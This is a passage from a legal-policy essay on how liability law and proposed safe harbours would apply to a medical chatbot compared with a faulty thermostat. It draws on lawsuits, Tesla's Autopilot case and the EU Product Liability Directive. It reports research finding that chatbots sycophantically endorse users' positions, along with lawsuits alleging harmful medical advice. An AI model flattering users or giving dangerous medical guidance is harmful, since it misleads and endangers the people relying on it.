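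A drafter should therefore not assume that developers already face strict liability for what their models say. A safe harbour that covered only strict liability might protect them from a claim that courts later reject. Negligence is a safer claim to start with, because an injured person can sue for it without showing that the chatbot is a product.

### The tests applied to the thermostat

If both systems count as products, five tests could apply. The thermostat passes through most of them without much argument:

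| Test | What the injured person must show | Result for the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The item departed from its intended design | Arguable: the code breaks the specification, but every unit has the same fault |
| Design defect, by consumer expectation | The product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect | Defective: people expect heating to work in frost |
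| Design defect, by risk and utility | The risks outweighed the cost of avoiding them, which usually requires a reasonable alternative design | Defective: the corrected line costs almost nothing and takes nothing away |
| Failure to warn | The maker omitted a warning that would have prevented the harm | Liable if it knew or should have known about the bug, though a warning would not excuse leaving it in |
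| Negligence | The maker failed to take reasonable care | Probably careless: one test below zero would have exposed the bug |

The chatbot is harder under all five.

### A manufacturing defect in a model

Manufacturing defects are usually errors in making a single unit. If a factory machine corrupted the memory of one thermostat, its owner would have a simple claim. The same would be true if a server held a damaged copy of the chatbot's parameters. But the man with the head injury was using the same undamaged model as everyone else.

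His lawyer could also argue that the developer's rules for how its model should behave are the intended design, and that the dangerous reply is therefore a faulty unit. OpenAI, for example, publishes such rules in its Model Spec. If the hypothetical developer had a similar document, the reply would almost certainly depart from it, just as the thermostat's code departs from its specification.

If a court treated a reply that broke the developer's rules as a manufacturing defect, care would be no defence. The developer would owe damages for any dangerous reply that broke its rules and caused harm, however well it had trained and tested the model. Developers would also have a reason to publish vaguer rulebooks. A court could avoid these results by treating the trained parameters as the design. The reply would then match the design, and the claimant would have to prove a design defect instead.

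### What users expect

Developers tell users that chatbots make mistakes and should not replace a doctor. A jury might conclude that people expect some bad answers and that the product was no more dangerous than they thought.

There is evidence against that conclusion. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes research published in *Science* in March 2026 on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. The 11 models tested endorsed a user's position 49 per cent more often than a human would. The researchers also studied 2,405 participants and found that sycophantic replies could leave people more convinced that they were right. People who know that chatbots make mistakes may still not expect one in a reply that approves their own plan.

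The consumer-expectation test also gives a jury no obvious way to account for how rarely an error occurs. Few people would expect a popular chatbot to recommend ibuprofen, even once, to a man who might be bleeding inside his skull. Applied that way, the test could make every serious error a defect. Some courts use it only where jurors can judge a product from everyday experience, and use the risk-utility test for complicated designs. A defendant in a chatbot case would surely ask for the risk-utility test.

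### Looking for a safer design

Under the risk-utility test, the man's lawyer would normally have to propose a reasonable alternative design. This could be the same thermostat with one line of code changed, but the chatbot has several possible alternatives, each with drawbacks that the jury would have to weigh.

One safeguard is a filter, a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it. Suppose the chatbot would produce ten dangerous replies in a million conversations, and the filter stops nine in ten dangerous replies but wrongly blocks one in a hundred harmless ones. The filter would stop nine dangerous replies and leave about 10,000 people without an answer to a harmless question. Many of them would lose nothing, but a few might have learned from the blocked reply that their chest pain needed an ambulance.

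A developer could instead train the chatbot to refuse a whole category of questions. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, rely on this idea in a suit they filed against OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT produced a schedule for cutting her anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days, without any doctor's approval, and that she died as a result. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their argument that advice about medication deserved as firm a rule as copyrighted text. The Model Spec does not let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but it gives less authority to the guidance on regulated medical advice.

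This alternative design is a shrewd choice because it comes from OpenAI's own rulebook. But the comparison is limited, because a company can check a reply for copyrighted text by comparing it with the original, whereas recognising dangerous advice requires medical judgement. The developer also has to train the model to follow a firm rule, and the model may sometimes fail to. A complete ban would also prevent the chatbot from answering simple questions, such as whether to take a tablet with food.

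The allegations are unproven. OpenAI called the circumstances "incredibly heartbreaking" and said newer models are better at identifying situations that need urgent attention. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused the death, which the family must prove separately.

The developer can also train the system further, but this can add new errors. Business Standard also describes research published in *Nature* in April 2026, in which five models trained to sound warmer became worse at several tasks, including medical knowledge, and more likely to endorse false beliefs. Retraining a chatbot may change its behaviour on subjects unrelated to the original fault, so the developer has to test those subjects again, whereas the engineer who corrects the thermostat can check every possible reading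 afterwards.

The developer may also struggle to show that the retraining worked. Suppose the new version gives dangerous advice half as often, once in 200,000 conversations. To detect that improvement, the developer would need nearly five million test conversations with each version, if it accepts the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 20 per cent risk of missing a real improvement. An expert who tells a jury that more training would have made the chatbot safer may have no practical way to prove it.

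The lawyer might point to a newer model that the developer already had, but a Californian case limits this argument. On 3 August 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled for the drug company Gilead, which patients had accused of delaying a safer HIV medicine to protect its profits from an older one. Legal Newsline's *Manufacturers can’t be sued for not rushing ‘better’ products to market* reports a nominal 6–1 vote. The majority feared that juries would second-guess complicated decisions about research and resources. But Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* reports that the patients had not claimed the older drug was defective. A chatbot user who does claim a defect could still cite the newer model as evidence that a safer design was feasible, but could not win merely because the developer might have released it sooner.

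Finally, the developer could have chosen not to release the system. Courts are reluctant to accept this as an alternative design, since any product would be safer if it were never sold. But the suggestion is not absurd for AI. Garcia alleged that Google refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot model to the public because of its safety and fairness policies. The engineers who had asked for the release then left Google and founded Character Technologies.

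All these options raise the question of how many dangerous replies are acceptable. For the thermostat the answer is none, because removing the bug costs almost nothing. The chatbot's developer can always reduce the rate further, but only by spending more or refusing more questions. The choice is uncomfortable because even a low rate can affect many people. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If that many people each had one conversation a week with the hypothetical chatbot, it would give dangerous advice 3,000 times a week.

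Whether 3,000 is too many depends partly on what those people would otherwise have done. Some would have seen a doctor, some searched the web and some done nothing. The risk-utility test lets a jury consider this, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate, so two juries could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. A developer therefore cannot find out in advance what rate is low enough. This uncertainty is a better argument for a safe harbour than any that applies to the thermostat.

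### Warnings about unpredictable errors

A developer that does not know which conversation will go wrong can give only general warnings. It could print "this chatbot can make mistakes" under every reply, or publish a measured failure rate of one in 100,000. A man with a headache could not learn from either warning that the reply he received was a bad one.

A general small-print warning to see a doctor may also be inadequate if the chatbot's reply persuades the user that he does not need one. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

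Still, warnings give defendants an advantage. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, a user generally cannot recover for an inadequate warning if they never read it or already knew the risk. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The defendants wanted her to show a history of paying attention to warnings, but Conway found no authority for that requirement.

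### Reasonable care in training and testing

In a negligence case the jury judges the developer's conduct, so the man does not have to prove exactly what went wrong inside the model. He must first show that the developer owed him a duty of care. In Garcia, Conway rejected the theory that the company had a special relationship with Sewell like that of a hospital with its patient. She accepted the simpler theory that the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

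The claimant must then show that the developer was careless, and industry custom does not settle this. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo the tug lost. A chatbot developer likewise cannot defend weak testing merely by showing that its competitors test as little.

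Suppose the developer tested the chatbot on 10,000 medical conversations before launch, saw no dangerous replies and released it to hundreds of millions of people. An expert could explain that a test of this size would probably miss such a rare failure. A jury might well find the test inadequate for a product with so many users.

A more careful developer might test its chatbot in a million conversations, find about ten dangerous replies, add a filter and keep watching for failures after release. It would have a good defence, but it would also have records showing that it knew the chatbot sometimes gave dangerous advice, which the man's lawyer would present to the jury. Developers may therefore fear that thorough testing will be used against them. A safe harbour that rewards testing could reduce that fear.

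Negligence is the liability test that carries over most easily from conventional devices like thermostats to learned systems like chatbots. Its drawback is that an injured person gets nothing if the developer was careful.

### Which standard of care scholars prefer

Kierans and colleagues argue that negligence law already gives potential legal weight to voluntary standards such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, because US courts ask what practice is reasonable. In their view, a developer that ignores the framework takes a legal risk today, even though no statute requires developers to follow it. They do not think current law is sufficient, however, and also recommend certification linked to caps on liability.

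A developer may follow a framework's guidance to measure and manage the risk that its chatbot will give bad medical advice, but the jury still has to decide whether a risk of one in 100,000 is acceptable. The hope that NIST will supply a "quick-fix solution" to software liability, which Choi describes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, may therefore be too optimistic.

Another school of thought would judge developers as professionals, as courts judge doctors. Juries would hear from other developers about how a competent developer trains and tests a model. This approach suits learned systems in one respect, because a bad answer from a model would not by itself make the developer liable, just as a doctor is not liable merely because a patient gets worse.

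The analogy with medicine is weak in two places. Medicine has licensing bodies and long-established practices, but AI developers have neither to the same degree. Professional custom also carries much more weight in malpractice cases than it did in the tugboat case, so if every developer tested too little, the custom would protect them all. Some versions of the proposal also restrict claims to people with something close to a contract with the developer, which would cover the man who used the chatbot but could exclude the thermostat owner's tenant and the families of people killed by a chatbot user.

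Some scholars would impose strict liability on the developers of dangerous models, by analogy with the rule for companies that use explosives. A company that demolishes a building with dynamite pays for the neighbour's broken windows even if it took every precaution. The rule covers uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care. It might suit a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it suits the medical chatbot poorly because each conversation carries a tiny risk and millions of people use such systems. There is also an economic argument for strict liability that does not depend on this analogy.

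Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, doubts that lawsuits are the right tool and would rather require vendors to disclose how they develop software. Courts would then not have to set an error rate, but disclosure alone does not compensate anyone.

### Dempsey's floor and safe harbour

The proposal closest to a safe harbour for AI was written for conventional software. Dempsey argues in *Standards for Software Liability* that warranty, negligence, product liability and certification all run into the same problem, which Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) states as "How buggy is too buggy?"

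Jim Dempsey, of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, divides security flaws into those a vendor should easily have found, those it could not reasonably have found, and those in between. He would set a legal floor for the product itself, with rules that make a vendor liable for shipping particular mistakes. Above that floor, a vendor that had followed approved development practices could use a safe harbour. According to Livesay (2024), *Stanford’s Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*, regulators would base the floor on common flaws that attackers routinely exploit, and technical standards for secure development would define the safe harbour.

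Dempsey designed his scheme for security, but it also works well for the thermostat. Confusing negative numbers with large positive ones is a familiar programming error, so a regulator could put it on a list of prohibited mistakes. The tenant would then win by showing the faulty line of code. If an obscure interaction between three components had caused the same failure, the maker could use the safe harbour by showing that it had carried out careful reviews and tests.

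The floor is hard to apply to the chatbot. The chatbot has no faulty line of code for a regulator to list, so the regulator would have to list bad behaviour instead, such as telling a patient to stop an anti-seizure drug without a doctor's help. If one such reply broke the rule, the floor would amount to strict liability for every listed error. If the rule allowed some errors, the regulator would have to set a maximum rate and choose which conversations to measure it on. Juries also struggle to decide what rate is acceptable, but a regulator could decide it once, in public and before anyone was hurt.

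Part of the floor applies easily to chatbots, because they also contain ordinary code. A rule could require a working age check for a service unsuitable for children, or a button for reporting dangerous replies. Anyone could verify that these features are present, and their absence resembles the defects that Conway accepted as part of the Character.AI app.

The process half is easier to apply to learned systems in theory, but it offers less assurance. A programmer who reviews the thermostat's code for known errors looks directly at what may cause harm. A chatbot developer can follow every step of a good training process and still get a worse model, as the *Nature* research on warmer chatbots suggests. An approved process for learned systems would therefore have to require new tests after each round of training and state what result is good enough for release. Without that threshold, a developer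 could record a very high error rate, release the system anyway and still claim protection.

Musser (2025) also argues in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* that most proposals define the standard of care but neglect what happens after a court finds a developer liable. This matters more for a chatbot than for a thermostat model with a few thousand owners. Millions of people may use the same version of a chatbot, and a finding that its training was defective could help everyone harmed by that version.

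So Dempsey's scheme would have to change to cover learned systems. The floor would combine rules for the ordinary code with maximum failure rates for the model, and the safe harbour would require both a sound process and a passing result. Even then, the man with the head injury would have a strong objection to a complete defence, because a regulator might reasonably allow one dangerous reply in 100,000 and he would still be the person who received it. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would at least let him show that the developer had ignored warnings about blood thinners.

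## Proving the cause, and who answers for later changes

To show that the developer had ignored warnings about blood thinners, the man with the head injury would have to obtain those warnings from the developer's files. He would need such evidence even without a safe harbour. A claimant who has shown that a product was defective, or its maker careless, must still prove that the defect or carelessness caused the harm.

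### Reproducing the reply

The man has to prove that the chatbot gave him the advice, that he followed it, that going to hospital that evening would have prevented some of the damage, and that a better chatbot would have sent him there. Doctors can testify about whether going that evening would have helped, as they do in any case of delayed treatment. Proving the rest depends on evidence of what the chatbot did and why.

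A saved conversation shows the reply but not what produced it. The reply may have depended on the exact version of the model, hidden instructions placed before the man's message, facts the system had stored from his earlier chats, and the random choice of words. Developers often change these things without changing the product's name. By the time an expert starts work, perhaps two years later, the company may have retired the version the man used. If she types his message into the current version and gets good advice, she learns almost nothing about the old one.

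Suppose the developer has kept the old version and gives her access. If that version gives the dangerous reply to his exact message one time in 50, she needs about 150 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. She could do that in an afternoon, but only with access. A good log would record the version, the hidden instructions and the random settings, and might let her reproduce the reply at the first attempt. But such logs also hold the medical details of millions of people who will never sue, so a duty to keep them puts those people's privacy at risk.

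### Whether a different choice would have helped

One test is enough to show that a corrected thermostat would have kept a tenant warm. Retraining a chatbot only changes how often it fails, so it is harder for someone the chatbot harmed to prove that retraining would have prevented the harm.

Suppose the man's lawyer proves that one more round of training would have halved the rate of dangerous replies. The chatbot gave 3,000 such replies that week, so the training would have prevented about 1,500, but the man cannot tell whether his was one of them. US courts ordinarily require a claimant to show that the defendant's failure more likely than not caused the harm, and if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced", the judge must rule for the defendant. With only this statistic, the man loses, and so would the other 2,999 people, although the training would have protected about half of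 them. If the lawyer instead proves that a filter would have stopped nine in ten dangerous replies, all 3,000 people could win, including the 300 or so whose replies the filter would have missed.

The man can make a stronger case with evidence about his own conversation. An expert can easily test a filter by running the recorded reply through it and seeing whether the filter blocks it. Testing a different training choice means retraining the model and sending it his message many times, which takes parameters, data and computers that the developer has and the man lacks. A lawyer who could argue either point should therefore raise the missing filter before the training.

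### The data Tesla could not find

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much a case can depend on one file. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which controls steering and speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

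Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the claimants tried for years to get this data from Tesla, but Tesla said it did not have it. In 2024 the claimants recovered the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker, who found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

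The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away, just under two seconds before impact at that speed, and then a pedestrian at 116 feet. The claimants argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla argued that the same data proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied hiding anything. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay what the claimants had spent retrieving it.

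The claimants never fully explained how the software had failed. Their expert Mary Cummings could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently, which their lawyers blamed on the "opaque" relationship between the systems. Bloom nevertheless allowed Cummings to testify that the car had detected obstacles and neither braked nor warned the driver (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025). A record of what the system detected and did was enough to put that question to the jury.

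A log could do the same for a chatbot user, but the user would have fewer ways to get it. The police had kept the Tesla's computer, so the claimants could find the data without Tesla's help. In a chatbot case, apart from the user's copy of the conversation, the evidence is on servers belonging to the developer or its customers.

### Europe's rules on proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, removes some of these obstacles. It replaces a law from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products that injure people, damage their property or destroy their private data. It applies to products first placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May.)

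The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product. Its recitals add that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, even if customers use the software only through the cloud. That settles most of the argument American courts are having about chatbots, but not all of it, because the recitals also state that information is not a product. Under the 1985 law, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper containing a harmful health tip was not a defective product. A developer could argue that bad medical advice is information too, and the man would reply that he is suing over the system that generated the advice.

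Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive helps them in two ways. First, once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records and present complicated material clearly. Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read the documents or attend hearings.

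The other form of help is a set of rebuttable presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it owes;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, which includes lacking a logging function the law requires; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

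If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume the causal link.

A further presumption applies when, even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant then has to show only that whichever of these they cannot prove is likely. According to the recitals, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. This is a real help to claimants, because many European courts normally demand a high degree of probability. It may still not help the man who can prove only that better training would have halved the failures, because the Directive does not define "likely". The developer can also rebut the presumption, perhaps with a scan showing that nobody could have treated the man's bleed in time.

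National parliaments must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Until they do, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a company. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey from about August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more states had draft legislation, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may make the presumption easier to obtain than the Directive permits.

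### Updates and continued learning

Under traditional product law, a manufacturer answers for the product as it was when it left the factory. The Directive keeps a version of this rule, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. But it cannot use this defence for defects in software, updates or a related online service, or for the lack of an update needed for safety, while these remain within its control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which for a cloud chatbot means as long as the service runs.

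A product's continued learning does not excuse the developer either. Courts must take into account a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale, and under the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Suppose the chatbot was safe in January, and an update in March made it warmer and worse at medicine. The developer answers for the March version. Releasing a better version in June does not by itself make the March version defective under the Directive.

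Under the recitals, a product counts as newly placed on the market if an update or the system's own learning changes it substantially. This restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire. It probably also means that a chatbot launched in 2025 could come under the new Directive when its developer replaces the underlying model, although courts will have to decide which changes are substantial.

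### Risks that nobody could have discovered

The Directive also contains a "development risk" defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The court looks at the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer cannot use the defence merely because it had not read the research. The court also looks at the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. If researchers publish a way to detect the defect, and they do so a year after launch, the developer of a cloud service can no longer defend itself by proving that the defect was undiscoverable at launch.

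This defence would probably fail in the man's case. Nobody may have noticed that the chatbot mishandles falls and blood thinners, but a tester with 300,000 realistic conversations would probably have seen a dangerous reply, so the defect was possible to discover, even if doing so was expensive. The defence fits better where the scientific knowledge does not exist, for example if a model behaved well in every known test but dangerously under conditions no researcher had thought to examine.

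Member states may depart from this part of the Directive. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

### What compliance is worth in Europe

Breaching a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that a product is defective, but complying with every rule creates no presumption that it is safe. The court must consider the relevant safety requirements along with all the other circumstances, and a compliant product can still be defective. Compliance is a complete defence only if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect. A voluntary standard cannot provide that defence, because the law did not require the company to follow it.

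The Directive also prevents member states from adding their own safe harbour. They may not limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person under the Directive, and the recitals rule out financial caps. If Germany passed a law protecting certified AI developers from damages, the developer could not use it against the man's product liability claim. Only the EU could create that protection, by amending the Directive.

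National governments have more freedom to set rules for claims based on fault. The Directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, so a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects must rely on other law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have set common rules on the disclosure of information and the burden of proof. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Any help the applicant gets with evidence therefore depends on her own country's law or other EU law.

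### California's AB 316

California has taken a much smaller step. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law still lets the developer argue that the reply did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The legislature banned the defence that the model acted by itself, but the developer may be able to use a similar one, that it could not have predicted what the model would do. The law also does not give the man logs or a presumption in his favour, so its main effect is to stop a company from treating its software as a separate wrongdoer.

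### Developer, deployer, user, criminal

Several companies may have shaped the reply. Suppose the developer licensed its model to a pharmacy chain, which fine-tuned it (trained it a little further on the chain's own examples) and offered it as a health assistant. An expert who has both versions can send each the man's message many times. If the developer's version nearly always tells him to go to hospital and the chain's version often recommends ibuprofen, the fine-tuning probably caused the reply. The expert can't make this comparison if either company has deleted its version.

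Under the Product Liability Directive, the man can sue the pharmacy as the maker of the finished product and the developer as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, he can collect the whole sum from either, and they must settle their shares between themselves. The developer is not liable if it proves that the pharmacy's design or instructions caused the defect. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer, but it is not liable for damage related to parts it did not modify.

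"Control" also includes modifications that the manufacturer authorises, so a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service probably remains responsible for defects the fine-tuning introduces. Responsibility is less clear when a developer publishes a model's parameters under a licence that allows changes, and a stranger retrains the model on his own machines. If the developer published the model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, the Directive does not apply to the developer, though a company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

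Users can also be at fault, as McGee was. Autopilot locked him out 23 times for inattention in the three months he owned his Tesla, and he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on. Before the crash, he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed limit. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it elsewhere. The claimants' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. Bloom held that a jury could still find Tesla liable, because an injury can have several causes and a defect need only be a substantial cause.

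In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla. It valued the claimants' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions*, 2026). Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

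Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida. Business groups told the court that the verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of claimants' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The case shows how a jury may divide fault, but the appeal court could still undo the result.

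Under the Product Liability Directive, by contrast, a third party's conduct does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person. If a European court found the car defective, Tesla would owe the couple full compensation and would have to pursue McGee for his share. The Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

The injured person's own fault can reduce the award in both systems. Marquette University Law School (2025) pointed out that a driver who sued Tesla for his own injuries would recover nothing in most US states if fault were divided the same way. The man with the head injury was the user, so the developer would surely tell the jury that he had ignored its advice to see a doctor.

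The problem is harder when a criminal is involved. The grandmother whom the burglar pushed downstairs would have a strong claim under the Directive if her camera was defective. The recitals say that a third party's exploitation of a security flaw should not reduce the manufacturer's liability. In the United States, her claim would depend heavily on whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the crime.

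A criminal who uses a chatbot to write malicious software is using an ability that many honest programmers want. The victim must therefore first show that providing this ability without better safeguards made the chatbot defective or its developer careless. A developer that has tested its model for hacking skills and published the results will struggle to argue that such a crime was unforeseeable. It has a better argument about causation, because the criminal might have succeeded with a rival's model or without any model. The developer's record of the criminal's conversations may be the best evidence of how much its model helped.

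### Who should bear the burden of proof

A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care is harder for the chatbot's victim to overcome than for the thermostat's. The tenant's expert can buy another thermostat, cool its sensor below freezing and watch the heating switch off. She may not need any company documents to show that the company skipped an obvious test. The man with the head injury would need test results, internal warnings and a retired version of the model, all of which the developer holds.

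The presumption in the amended SB 813 would therefore have favoured the developer, while the one in the Product Liability Directive favours the claimant. If a case is too complex for the claimant to prove, a European court may presume a defect. A Californian court would have presumed that a certified developer took care, however complex the case.

Supporters of the Californian approach reasonably reply that a certifier's judgement deserves some weight, because a certifier that has examined the developer's tests and records knows more than the claimant or the jury. But this is persuasive only if the certifier examined the danger that later hurt someone. A certificate based on tests for biological weapons is almost no evidence that a model's advice on head injuries is safe.

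If drafters want the law to presume that certified developers took care, they can attach conditions that reduce the disadvantage to victims. The law could require developers to keep a copy of each released model, its hidden instructions and its test results for as long as people can bring claims. To protect privacy, developers could preserve individual conversations only after someone reports harm. The law could also require them to disclose the relevant records once a claim is plausible, under the kind of confidentiality orders that European courts can make.

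A developer should lose the presumption whenever it cannot produce a record it had to keep, whatever the reason, and should then have to prove its care with the evidence it still has. This would be safer than a rule limited to deliberate concealment, which would not have applied to Tesla because Bloom did not find enough evidence that the company had withheld the crash data intentionally.

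## Choosing the legal form of the protection

A safe harbour can take at least seven legal forms. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest and shows what the man with the head injury would have to do under each if the chatbot's developer had met an approved standard.

| Legal form | What the man must do to win |
|---|---|
| The jury hears that the developer complied | Prove his claim as usual, and persuade the jury that the standard did not ask enough |
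| Presumption that any contrary evidence removes | Introduce some evidence of carelessness, then prove his claim as usual |
| Presumption that shifts the burden of persuasion | Convince the jury that the presumed fact is false, sometimes in a way the statute prescribes |
| No punitive damages | Prove his claim as usual, and receive compensation only |
| Cap on damages | Prove his claim as usual, and bear any loss above the cap |
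| Affirmative defence | Prove his claim, and defeat the developer's proof that it met the conditions of the defence |
| Immunity except for intent or recklessness | Prove that the developer meant to cause harm or knowingly ignored a serious danger |

The ranking is approximate, because a form of protection that leaves the claim intact can still be worth more to a company than one that affects who wins. Without punitive damages, Tesla would have owed $43 million in the Benavides case instead of $243 million. A presumption that disappeared once the claimants produced contrary evidence would probably have saved it nothing, because they had plenty of that evidence.

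### Compliance as evidence

The weakest form of protection is roughly what US law already provides. Under the Restatement's 1998 volume on product liability, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk that the rule addresses. If the product complies, the jury may take that into account but can still find a defect.

Under the Restatement's commentary, a judge may in rare cases treat compliance as conclusive. The safety rule should be recent and address the exact design or warning in dispute, and the judge should be confident that experts wrote it through a full and fair process. The flammability test that Riegel's pyjamas passed would not have qualified, because the textile industry devised it. These conditions are also a sensible minimum for any statute that gives a standard more weight than the ordinary rule does.

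Congress has written the ordinary rule into its main product safety laws. The Consumer Product Safety Act provides that compliance with federal product rules "shall not relieve any person from liability at common law", and the vehicle safety law quoted earlier has a similar clause.

A clause that preserves common-law claims does not save all of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver who had crashed a 1987 Accord argued that it should have had an airbag. The federal standard then in force deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint so that airbags would be introduced gradually. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a state claim demanding an airbag would defeat that purpose, even though the statute preserved common-law liability. If Congress adopted an AI standard that offered developers a choice of safeguards, a developer could likewise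 argue that a state claim demanding a particular safeguard would defeat the standard's purpose. A drafter who wants injury claims to survive should therefore say that they survive even when a claimant faults the developer for choosing one permitted option over another.

### Two kinds of presumption

Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, the duty to put forward some evidence on a point, from the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the jury of it. California's Evidence Code has a kind of presumption for each. Courts there presume that a correctly addressed and properly posted letter arrived. If the addressee testifies that it never came, the presumption disappears and the jury weighs the evidence on both sides. Courts also presume that a ceremonial marriage is valid, but anyone who disputes this has to prove the marriage invalid rather than just raise a doubt.

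Both kinds of presumption help a defendant in a negligence case less than one might expect, because the claimant already carries both burdens. Even if the developer has no certificate, the man with the head injury must introduce evidence that the developer was careless and convince the jury. He would have to do the same if the law presumed that the developer took care.

Presumptions matter more where the law would otherwise put the burden of proof on the company. In California, once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. A presumption that a certified model is not defective would shift that burden to the claimant, but a presumption that its developer took care would not, because such a claim does not depend on whether the developer took care.

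Legislators can strengthen a presumption by specifying what a claimant must prove to rebut it. Under a Texas product liability statute, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard governing the risk that caused the harm. The claimant can rebut the presumption by proving either that the standard was inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's decision about the standard.

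The Gryc family could probably have won even under this rule, since they proved that the flammability test was weak and that Riegel knew it. But the rule would have required them to prove the test inadequate, which is expensive. Few people injured by an AI model could afford to do the same for a technical standard hundreds of pages long.

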